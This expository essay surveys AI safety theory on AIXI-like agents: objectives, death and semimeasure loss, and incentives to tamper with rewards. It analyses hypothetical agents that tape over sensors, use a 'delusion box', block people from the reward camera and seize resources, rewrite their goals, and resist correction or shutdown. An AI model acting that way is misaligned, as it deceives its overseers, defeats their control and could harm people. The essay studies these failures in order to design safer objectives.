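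The knowledge-seeker behaves differently from AIXI in the two environments from earlier, A with a weight of 0.8 and B with 0.2. Action 1 gives the same percept in both, so the agent expects that percept with certainty and the utility is −1. Action 2 leads to one percept with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is −(0.8² + 0.2²) = −0.68. The knowledge-seeker therefore tries action 2 even if it has only one step left, whereas AIXI tried it only if at least five remained.

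Suppose a third action shows the agent one of four symbols at random. The symbols reveal nothing about the environment, but each has a probability of only 1/4.

| Last action | Expected utility | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information about the environment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | −0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Watch random symbols | −0.25 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that seeks improbable or surprising percepts will watch random noise. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, placed a source of random percepts next to the agent's starting point in a grid world. Two agents of this kind stopped exploring and kept watching the noise. A third agent, which sought information about which environment it was in, ignored the noise.

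Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had introduced this third design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). They proved that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks, and that it avoids inescapable traps. Jan Leike notes in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that seeking surprise and seeking information coincide when every candidate environment is deterministic. In the table, the two differ only for the random symbols.

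In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau also gave a reason to expect that such an agent won't deceive itself. He argued that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows any information it would plant. But few designers want an agent whose only goal is to learn, and this property doesn't help much with other goals.

### Goals that have no best policy

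Some utility functions over endless histories leave the agent with no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent scores 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at step t, and 0 if it never takes that action. Acting at step 10 scores 0.9, and acting at step 100 scores 0.99. Whatever step the agent chooses, it would score higher by waiting one more step, but if it always waits, it scores 0.

Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) had used almost the same example to show how an agent could go wrong. At each step, his agent compares actions by the highest utility it could still approach after taking them. Waiting always keeps utilities closer to 1 within reach, so the agent keeps waiting and ends up with nothing.

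Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous. The first n steps of any infinite history could continue in many ways, including stopping. As n grows, the highest and lowest utilities among all these continuations must both approach the utility of the infinite history. Roughly speaking, events in the distant future can make only a tiny difference. The example breaks this condition at the history in which the agent waits forever, which is worth 0, because however long the agent has waited, some continuations are worth almost 1.

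Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. For any positive tolerance, there is a step after which nothing can change the utility by more than that tolerance. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many deterministic ways to act up to that step, and one of them must be best to within the tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, some sequence of these nearly best policies converges to a policy that achieves the maximum.

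Discounted returns with bounded rewards are continuous, since the rewards after a late enough step add almost nothing to the total. Any utility that depends only on events before a fixed deadline is also continuous. But the condition excludes some harmless goals, such as pressing a button exactly once in an endless life, because a second press would make the agent fail however late it came. This goal has an obvious best policy, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist.

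A designer can also satisfy the condition by making waiting forever worth 1 instead of 0. The function in the example is then continuous, but waiting forever becomes the best policy. A deadline at step 1,000 is closer to the original intention, and the agent then acts at exactly that step. Mennen suggests accepting a small loss instead. For a tolerance of 0.01, the agent starts by picking a policy worth more than 0.99, such as acting at step 101, and never reconsiders. If it chose again at every step, it could keep choosing a later step to act.

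### When a model stops predicting

AIXI can't avoid semimeasure loss by discarding the programs that stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can separate them from the programs that continue forever. Given the history h and an action a, the loss is 1 minus the total probability of all possible next percepts e:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ξ(e | h, a)

Suppose just before six the robot's mixture gives probability 0.5 to "clean", 0.3 to "dirty" and 0.2 to no percept. The robot's utility is 1 for "clean" and 0 for "dirty", and it has used the vacuum for only two hours.

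If we read the loss as the agent's death, the interaction has a 20% chance of ending before six. The designer then has to assign a utility to a day that ends early. If that utility is 0.4, the expected utility is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58.

We can also interpret the loss as ignorance. On this view, 20% of the weight belongs to models that make no prediction about the next reading, but the reading will still arrive, so the probability of "clean" could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter represent this ignorance with the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the mixture does.

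To choose an action, the agent needs one number from this set. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a utility that is never negative is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the model definitely assigns to histories with a utility of at least b. Unassigned probability counts only if every possible continuation would have a utility of at least b. The result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the agent prepares for the worst case. For the robot, the result is 0.5.

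Solomonoff's normalisation removes the loss by ignoring the silent models at each step and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1. The robot's expected utility is then 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. With the Choquet integral, a computer that can approximate a continuous utility function from below can also approximate the resulting values from below, which isn't always possible under the death reading. But this technical advantage doesn't directly lead to a better approximation of AIXI.

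### A perilous environment

The choice between these readings can determine what the agent does. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 probability that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so the weights of all steps add up to 1.

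An agent that always takes action 1 earns 1 in total. An agent that always takes action 2 is paid at step t only if it has survived t risks, which has probability 2^(−t). This policy is worth the sum of 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) over all steps, or 2/3. If we normalise the loss away, the agent never dies and the same policy is worth 2.

Under the ignorance reading, the value depends on which rewards are possible. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 forever, and always taking action 2 has value 4/3. If 0 is also possible, the value falls to 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

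| Treatment of the loss | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, which counts as 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Death counts as 0, with 3 subtracted from every reward | −2 | −1/3 | Action 2 |

The last row reverses the first because the agent can influence how long the interaction lasts. Subtracting 3 from each reward lowers the total by 3 for an endless history but by only 1.5 for a history that stops after one reward, which makes short histories relatively better.

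The reversal can also happen without negative rewards. If we subtract c from each reward, action 1 is worth 1 − c and action 2 is worth (2 − c)/3, so action 2 is better when c exceeds 0.5. With c = 0.8, both rewards are still positive, but action 1 is worth 0.2 and action 2 is worth 0.4.

### Death and the zero point of reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an agent treats semimeasure loss exactly like a chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. It also shows that when rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it. When all rewards are negative, the same agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

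Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might exploit this dependence. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself enough to threaten people. They offer the idea tentatively, acknowledging that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence would be a significant design problem.

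In Wyeth and Hutter's version, u assigns a number to every finite history, so the designer has to decide explicitly what each possible death is worth. Adding the same constant to all utilities, including those of histories that end, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so the designer can no longer change the agent's attitude to death by accident when shifting the utilities.

An agent that doesn't know its environment also has trouble learning how likely it is to die. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to the perilous environment and 0.1 to a safe version in which action 2 always yields 2. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the perilous environment, and the agent can't observe its own death. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds shift towards the safe version by a factor of two. After ten survivals, the perilous environment has a weight of less than 1%, even if it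 is the true one.

Martin and colleagues prove that this happens generally. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path falls to zero, whatever the true risk. Its beliefs about other paths may not change. For example, an AIXI that always takes a safe action instead of jumping off a cliff gets no evidence about the jump and may go on believing that it would be fatal. It becomes convinced that risks are harmless only if it takes them and survives.

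### Does every policy maximise some utility?

Because u can be chosen freely, some researchers have questioned whether utility maximisation means anything. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo have pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Any policy maximises the function that is 1 for the histories the policy can produce and 0 for all others. For example, a robot that stands still all day maximises a function that is 1 if it stands still all day and 0 otherwise.

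If the robot's life is endless, the continuity requirement rules out this exact function, because a single movement in the distant future would lower the utility from 1 to 0. We can make the function continuous by setting the utility to 1 − 2^(−t) if the robot first departs from its policy at step t, and to 1 if it never does. The robot's policy is still the best one under this new function.

The objection doesn't make utility-based AIXI vacuous, because the designer chooses u first, and u and the prior together determine which policies are best. But it does undermine arguments that start from behaviour. If all we know about a capable agent is that it maximises some utility function, we can't conclude that it will gather resources or resist being switched off, since the robot whose utility function favours standing still has no use for resources.

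Such arguments predict behaviour only if u is restricted. Suppose the robot's utility can depend only on the sensor's reading at six. If it knows that vacuuming would produce a "clean" reading and stands still anyway, it can't prefer "clean" to "dirty". If it prefers "clean", we can predict that it will fetch a broom when the vacuum breaks. Without the restriction, anything it did after the vacuum broke would fit some utility function that also fits its earlier behaviour.

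Other restrictions include allowing only rewards that depend on the latest step, and favouring utility functions with short descriptions. The second does little to favour goals about outcomes over goals about actions, because "stand still" is about as short as "have a clean floor". An argument that an AI system will seek power therefore needs evidence that the system's goals concern outcomes in the world and that many different plans could serve them. AIXI's definition can't provide this evidence for any other system.

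### Finding the floor in a learned model

A utility function over histories can depend only on the agent's actions and percepts, not on the state of the floor. It could penalise taping the sensor, but Mennen warns that the agent would exploit any flaw in such a rule.

His own proposal gives u access to the programs in AIXI's mixture. The last part of Hutter's formula already adds up the weights of all programs q that fit a given history. Mennen moves the utility inside that sum:

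Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} u(q, a₁…aₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

A program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens in that program's world, including events the agent never observes. The utility function can therefore depend on the floor itself, in every program whose world contains one.

The floor is hard to recognise in a program. One program might simulate the room atom by atom, another might store a map of dirty patches, and a third might contain only a rule for generating sensor readings, with no floor. All three could output the same percepts. The designer can't inspect every program in advance, but u has to assign a number to each, including the third.

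Hibbard makes the task more manageable by letting the agent learn first. It explores for a training period and then selects the single model that best explains its history, taking both fit and simplicity into account. The designer's utility function contains specifications, such as a description or pictures of a person, and an algorithm matches them to structures in the learned model. If q is that model and z stands for a possible history of its internal states, the utility of the agent's history h is

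u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

The agent thus averages over what might be going on inside the model, given what it has seen.

Hibbard's first example has three switches that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them breaks the pattern 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the switches and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, which the designer specified only as "the environment variable that is not observed". It can also overwrite its own observations. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the right model, and proves that it will then leave its observations alone, because overwriting them would make its guesses worse. Under the example's rules, an agent that had gone 70 steps without seeing the switches would guess correctly only about 72% of the time.

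This reason for keeping the sensors accurate depends on randomness in the environment. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe the world. He presents the method through examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. A specification may also match nothing in the learned model, or match several things. In the example, a second unobserved switch would make the specification ambiguous.

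Further learning can also change the match. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard writes the utility as a function of the entire history because the model depends on the entire history. If the robot's first model has a variable for "dirt" and a better model replaces it with separate variables for dust, stains and crumbs, the algorithm has to match the owner's word to variables again, and the formula doesn't guarantee the match the owner would choose. Hibbard expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to write flexible specifications, and accepts that the method can't work for an agent placed in an entirely unknown environment.

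*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* instead considers an agent that never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may take substantial resources. The robot's reward could be the true state of the floor, and the experiment could be a thorough inspection. The reward is then no longer a function of what the agent has observed. Someone still has to specify which experiments measure the right quantity.

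The designer could also leave the description to machine learning. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that advanced AI systems will have learned utility functions, not hand-written ones. One network might model the world while a second, trained on examples that people have judged, scores the model's states. The second network learns how "clean floor" relates to the model's variables, so nobody has to define it in those terms.

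But the examples record only what the judges could see. If the owner approved a few dirty floors because the light was poor, the network might learn to score how clean a floor looks to her. Dewey's value learner has a similar problem, since its designers must specify what counts as evidence about the utility function. In both methods, the designers choose good evidence about the floor instead of describing it, which is probably easier but leaves room for error. A planner that searches widely for high-scoring states is likely to find some that the network scores too highly.

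## What each kind of objective gives an agent reason to do to its reward signal

The cleaning robot could have any of four objectives: the reward it receives, a utility over its percepts, a utility over the states of a model it has learned, or a utility it is still learning from its owner. If four robots predict and plan equally well and work in identical rooms, but each has a different one of these objectives, then any difference in how they treat the sensor or their own programs comes from the objective. Theorists have studied the first robot most, because AIXI also maximises received reward.

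### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make the best-known argument about such agents in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). Cohen explains it step by step in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter gave a shorter version in an October 2022 article in The Decoder.

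The argument starts by imagining that the designers have a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 and is always right about how good the world is. No real designer has such a box, but assuming one means that nobody can blame a bad outcome on rewarding the wrong thing. The number still has to reach the agent, so the designers point a camera at the box, run the image through software that reads digits, and feed the result to the agent as its reward. They can't just type "make the world better" into the computer, because nobody knows how to write a program that turns this sentence into a rule for choosing actions. Cohen says he has seen no convincing proposal for such a program, but he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

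The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward, and two hypotheses fit that experience equally well. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so even a long and perfectly accurate record of rewards cannot show which model is right.

The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box (the distal model) or the number the camera records (the proximal model) by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the designers wired the camera to the reward. It then discards the distal model and plans to maximise the number the camera records.

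The paper would only work until somebody noticed it and switched the agent off. An agent that adds up rewards over a long future therefore has reason to keep people away from the camera and to protect it from asteroids and cosmic rays. More protection always helps a little, so in Cohen's example the agent would still act to raise its probability of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. This protection takes energy that people need for growing food and everything else, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave none for us.

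Cohen argues that even if the agent only overwrote the memory cell that holds its reward, it would still have to secure the computer, because people could discover the change the next day and shut the agent down.

### Six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions. Cohen grants that several of them could fail, though the sixth seems clear to him.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
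| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system trained for one narrow task may do it well without any such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | Designers can deliberately build an agent that plans differently, such as the pessimistic agents that Cohen has worked on |
| It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one | In a simple setting, the distal model may be much simpler |
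| Testing the two models costs little | The agent may count only the next few rewards, or expect to lose a great deal if somebody catches it |
| Its actions are varied enough to let it take control of its reward | It may be able to do nothing except choose chess moves |
| It would beat less capable opponents in a contest for control | People or other AI systems may be strong enough to stop it |

The third assumption can fail for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a short hypothesis, while the rival proximal model has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on the computer's output. The program would also struggle to test the proximal model, because it can only make chess moves. For an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job, the proximal model adds very little complexity.

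In AIXI, a model's prior depends on the length of its program. Suppose the proximal program is d bits longer than the distal one. Honest work keeps the number on the box at 0.6, and setting up the paper takes time, which lowers the number to 0.5 for one step. If the distal model is true, the agent loses 0.1 by running the test. If the proximal model is true, it receives 1 instead of 0.6 at every step from then on. When the two outcomes are weighted by the models' priors, the test is worthwhile if the agent has more than 2^d/4 steps left.

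With d = 10, an agent with more than 256 steps left will run the test. With d = 30, it needs more than 268 million steps left, or about eight and a half years at one step per second. An agent that counts only its next five rewards skips the test if d is 5 or more. The argument therefore depends heavily on long horizons. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way.

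Designers might try to increase d through training, by holding up pieces of paper themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But the proximal model could then become "reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which is only slightly longer and just as dangerous. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether many such additions could make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider.

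The possibility of punishment can matter more than the time the test takes. Suppose the two models are equally likely and the agent believes that, with probability s, people will catch it testing and switch it off for good. If s is above 1/4, it will not run the test, however long its horizon. With d = 10, a probability of about 0.07% is enough to deter it. The same kind of caution kept AIXI from ever trying action 2 when environment C had enough weight. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a quick and safe experiment, such as a brief change that nobody sees. That is plausible, but it depends on the agent's opportunities and beliefs. AIXI forms hypotheses and values information by definition, but its prior and horizon determine whether it runs the test.

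The last two assumptions concern power. An agent that would lose a contest with people has reason to leave the camera alone, since people would respond to tampering by switching the agent off. Good behaviour in a weaker agent is therefore little evidence that a stronger one would behave well. Cohen also doubts that we could rely on other AI systems to guard against such an agent. If they also maximise long-run reward, the strongest agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they have no reason to refuse. This argument would not apply to guards with short horizons or a different kind of objective.

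### The delusion box

Cohen's agent discovers that it can control its input. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) had earlier asked which agents would use such control. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would seize its reward channel, according to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article. Ring and Orseau compared AIXI-like agents that differed only in their utility functions and in how they weighted the future.

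Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action for the world and a small program dₜ for the box. If the world sends the observation oₜᵉ, the agent receives

oₜ = dₜ(oₜᵉ)

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The rest of the world cannot read the program, so nobody can react to it.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
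|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many candidate environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box would cut off information about the world |

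A reinforcement-learning agent may be unsure whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from the world without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, since the reward is 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it gives at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5, and may use it at lower values of P.

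The goal-seeking agent may fake reaching its goal at a much lower probability that faking will work, because it halves the value of success with each step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes seven steps and faking it takes one, a probability above 1/64 is enough. This agent has no reward signal, so replacing reward with a utility function does not remove the problem if the utility depends only on what the agent observes.

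The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward, so it can leave the rest of each observation unchanged and still receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's own code. In a simplified case, the only other program the agent could become is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own observations to 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, and it gets less if the code changes. Its rewards then equal the utilities of a survival agent, which gets 1 for every step on which it still has its original code, so both agents have the same best policy.

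This matches the last stage of Cohen's argument, where the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum and can improve only its security. Ring and Orseau's argument is informal and assumes an agent that already knows its environment. They expect, but do not prove, that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way.

### Agents that can rewrite their own objective

The delusion box changes what the agent perceives, but an agent with access to its own program might change its utility function instead. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would refuse to do this, because its goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that this holds for only one of three natural ways to calculate the value of a plan.

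In this model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and the utility function it will have at the next step. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function but predicts that changing the function won't affect how it acts. A realistic agent also scores the future with its current function, but it predicts how the change will affect its actions.

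Suppose the robot's utility function assigns 1 to each hour with a "clean" reading, and there is no tape in the house. While it vacuums in the first hour, it can also install a new utility function that assigns 1 to every hour, whatever the reading. The new function would give it no reason to keep vacuuming, so assume it would then stand still.

| Value function | Keeps its objective | Installs the new one | What it does |
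|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 8 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Realistic | 7 | 0 | Keeps its objective |

If the hedonistic or the ignorant robot makes the change, the floor stays dirty all day. Everitt and colleagues prove both results in general. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by setting its utility function to 1 forever. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it do this by submitting a command. Afterwards it cares only that nobody changes the function back. An ignorant agent does not seek out such changes, but it may damage itself by accident because it sees no reason to avoid doing so.

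Agents designed with a fixed boundary around them are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI has such a boundary, so the result is related to the anvil problem.

A 2016 theorem establishes that any change a realistic agent makes to itself is harmless as judged by its original utility function. Whatever policy the agent switches to will keep choosing the best actions, at least in the situations that actually arise. Hibbard had earlier proved that such an agent will not modify its utility function, but he assumed that it changes itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem drops this assumption, so it also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. Designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which leaves the agent free to make useful changes such as speeding up its code.

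The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and it does not cover percepts. A realistic chess agent that maximises reward received will not replace its goal, but it may alter the chess program so that every game counts as a win. Likewise, a realistic robot that maximises its sensor's readings will keep that objective and put tape on the sensor to serve it.

Preserving an objective is also a disadvantage if the objective is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If the agent learns people's values through a series of changes to that function, it has reason to stop the learning. It may also remove any random exploration its designers built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

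### Rewards that depend on the state

A designer could try to avoid these problems by basing reward on the state of the world. A textbook Markov decision process has a fixed reward function R(s, a). If R is 1 whenever the floor is clean, taping over the sensor doesn't change R, and the best policy is to vacuum. But this assumes that the robot learns from R itself. If the designer instead defines R on the sensor's reading, taping may be the best policy, and nothing in the model marks it as tampering. A model can represent tampering only if it includes both the reward the designer intends and the reward the robot receives.

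The corrupt-reward process, which Everitt and colleagues defined in 2017, includes both a true reward and an observed reward, which a corruption function can make different from the true one. They judge a policy only by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment. Their impossibility theorem applies when any true reward function could be combined with any corruption function. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

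Suppose a house robot spends each of t steps either in the shower or baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 in both places. In one world, baking is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, but water has short-circuited the sensor. In the other, the shower is truly worth 1 and baking 0, but a fault in the kitchen inflates the observed reward. A robot that bakes for k steps earns a true reward of k in the first world and t − k in the second. The best policy for each world earns t, so the robot's regret is t − k in the first and k in the second. At least one of these is t/2 or more. No learning method can prevent this, because both worlds produce the same observations.

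The house robot cannot solve its problem by experiment because it needs to learn which rewards to trust, and every experiment gives it only more observed rewards. Cohen's agent could use an experiment because it needed to learn what determines the reward it receives, which it could find out using the piece of paper.

Some restriction on the corruption is therefore necessary, but modest restrictions may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues consider environments without traps in which certain states are guaranteed to be free of corruption, a limited number of the other states are corrupt, and high true rewards are common. Even in these environments, a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for corruption can have close to the worst possible regret.

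They found two approaches more promising. One gives the agent other sources of information, such as stories about how people behave or a supervisor's judgments, so that it doesn't have to judge a corrupt state only by the reward observed there. The other is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among many options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. If 1,000 states have a high observed reward and ten of them are corrupt, a random choice among them lands on a corrupt state 1% of the time. An agent that picks the highest observed reward will choose a corrupt state whenever a fault has produced that reward. Quantilisation reduces the risk only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and it somewhat reduces the agent's performance.

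### Judging the future by the current reward function

In many systems, a program called the reward function takes a description of the state and returns the reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a way to remove an agent's reason to change this program. An ordinary agent at step t plans for

Rₜ(sₜ) + γRₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) + γ²Rₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂) + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is whatever reward function is running at step t + 1. The agent can raise this sum by reaching better states or by installing a more generous function. Under their principle, current-reward-function optimisation, it plans for

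Rₜ(sₜ) + γRₜ(sₜ₊₁) + γ²Rₜ(sₜ₊₂) + …

so a change to the program adds nothing in itself. In their example with rocks and diamonds, the standard agent tampers with its reward function and the modified agent does not. The contrast is the same as between the hedonistic and the realistic agent, in a form closer to the way people build reinforcement learning systems.

The agent needs to have the reward function and apply it to states it has only predicted. AIXI has no such function, so the principle applies only to an agent with a utility function or to a system that plans with a model and can access its own reward code.

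*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem. If the robot glues a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera, the reward function stays the same but returns a high number for the picture, so judging the picture by the current function doesn't help.

The same paper describes feedback tampering. Designers often train the reward function on people's judgments, since good reward functions are hard to write by hand. An agent that can influence those judgments may be able to steer its next reward function towards one that always gives the maximum reward. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function gains nothing from making the next one more generous. But if it foresees that an update will change its behaviour, it has reason to prevent the update, even one that would correct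 a mistake.

### The cleaning robot under four objectives

The table compares the four robots, assuming that each one predicts the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current objective. In every row, a hedonistic robot would gain from rewriting its objective.

| Objective | Does the robot gain by covering the sensor? | Does it gain by changing its objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Received reward | Yes, if the tape is likely enough to hold | No, since a changed robot would collect less reward, but it may gain by altering whatever produces the reward |
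| Utility over percepts | Yes, unless the utility penalises every such trick | No, since a changed robot would produce fewer of the percepts it values |
| Utility over modelled world states | No, if its model is accurate and identifies the floor correctly | No, since a changed robot might leave the floor dirty |
| Uncertain utility learned from people | No, if it treats readings and answers only as evidence of what they want | No, if one fixed rule covers all the learning, but yes if the learning works by replacing its objective |

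The first two robots behave alike because tape changes exactly what they value. The third has to consider what the tape would do to the floor in its model. The tape would clean nothing and would make new dirt harder to notice. The term *wireheading* covers many forms of this self-deception and comes from experiments in which rats received electrical stimulation in the brain's pleasure centre. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility over modelled states as the natural way to avoid it.

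One objection is that the agent then needs an accurate model. The same piece replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their utility function. This reply holds for gross errors, but a robot could predict its percepts perfectly and still connect the word "floor" to the wrong variable. It would then optimize that variable, with no reason to suspect a mistake.

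The fourth robot's incentives depend on how it learns its objective. Suppose it has to find out whether its owner cares more about dirt or noise. If noise matters more, it can earn 8 points by standing still all day, but if dirt matters more, it can earn at most 7. If her answer sets the robot's objective, the robot gains a point by asking a leading question that makes her say "noise" instead of "dirt".

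Suppose instead that the robot treats her preference as an unknown fact and assigns a probability of 0.7 to her caring more about dirt. If its question would make her say "noise" whichever she cares about more, her answer is not evidence, so the probability stays at 0.7 and the robot gains nothing from the trick. The agent cannot manipulate this second kind of learning process at all. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls it uninfluenceable and compares it to Bayesian updating.

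As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, the paper also describes an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm therefore has reason to tell the user the password. People have many biases that an agent could exploit, even by accident, so designers of the safer kind of robot need a model of how its questions influence a person's answers. If the model leaves out the effect of leading questions, the robot will count an answer it led the person to give as evidence.

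### Is reward a signal or a target?

The received-reward robot tampers because nothing in its objective refers to the purpose of the reward. A critic of this line of research considers this omission a defect of the model. The critic raised the objection in July 2026 under the launch announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that uses variants of AIXI to study risks and safeguards. Its founders believe that long-horizon reinforcement learning agents that keep learning will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they say this claim needs to be made more rigorous.

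The commenter accepted that one can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but saw little reason to expect that the systems people train will do so. Developers use reward as a signal to elicit the behaviour they want. In a simple computer game, an agent too weak to cheat can treat the score as its target and do exactly what they hoped. When that stops working, they change the method, because a system that ignores what they mean is of little use to them. On this view, it is unsurprising that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne found reward to be an ineffective signal for the learners they studied, since it never had to be effective for those learners.

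The objection also applies to the part of the 2022 paper about assistance games, in which an agent tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer. The commenter thought assistance games were a better model of the real problem, but complained that the paper combines a learner at the theoretical limit with a very crude form of communication. People learn what others want even though they know they perceive the world through their eyes and ears, and an AI system that understands its own camera need not be worse at this.

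The commenter also argued that current practice partly solves the signalling problem. Developers first train a model on data that people share, which may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. They then reward it over short episodes that they can judge fairly well, and will lengthen those episodes only if the signal keeps working. The commenter asked for an example of a series of agents, each better than the last at the assistance game, until one suddenly becomes as insensitive to the signal as AIXI.

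The announcement contains part of an answer. AIXI Labs describes the central problem as teaching an agent to act competently on our behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching. The commenter wants a similar problem studied, so the disagreement is partly about which model captures it best. Cole Wyeth, one of the founders, provisionally holds that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problem. The organisation also plans to test its ideas on agents built from language models, but does not advocate training those models to be more like AIXI.

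Cohen had given a more direct answer in his interview with Hear This Idea. He considers an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It cannot know in advance what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent may be able to interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. He also doubts that a system could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to.

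This reply shows that a general agent needs some channel through which it learns what to do, but not that the agent will value the channel itself. The robot that treats its owner's answers as evidence about a fixed fact uses such a channel and has no reason to fake the answers. Cohen allows for this possibility, saying that an agent which "believes reward comes from winning at chess" and one which "just wants to win at chess" are the same agent. He adds that getting such an agent requires an enormous bias towards the intended interpretation.

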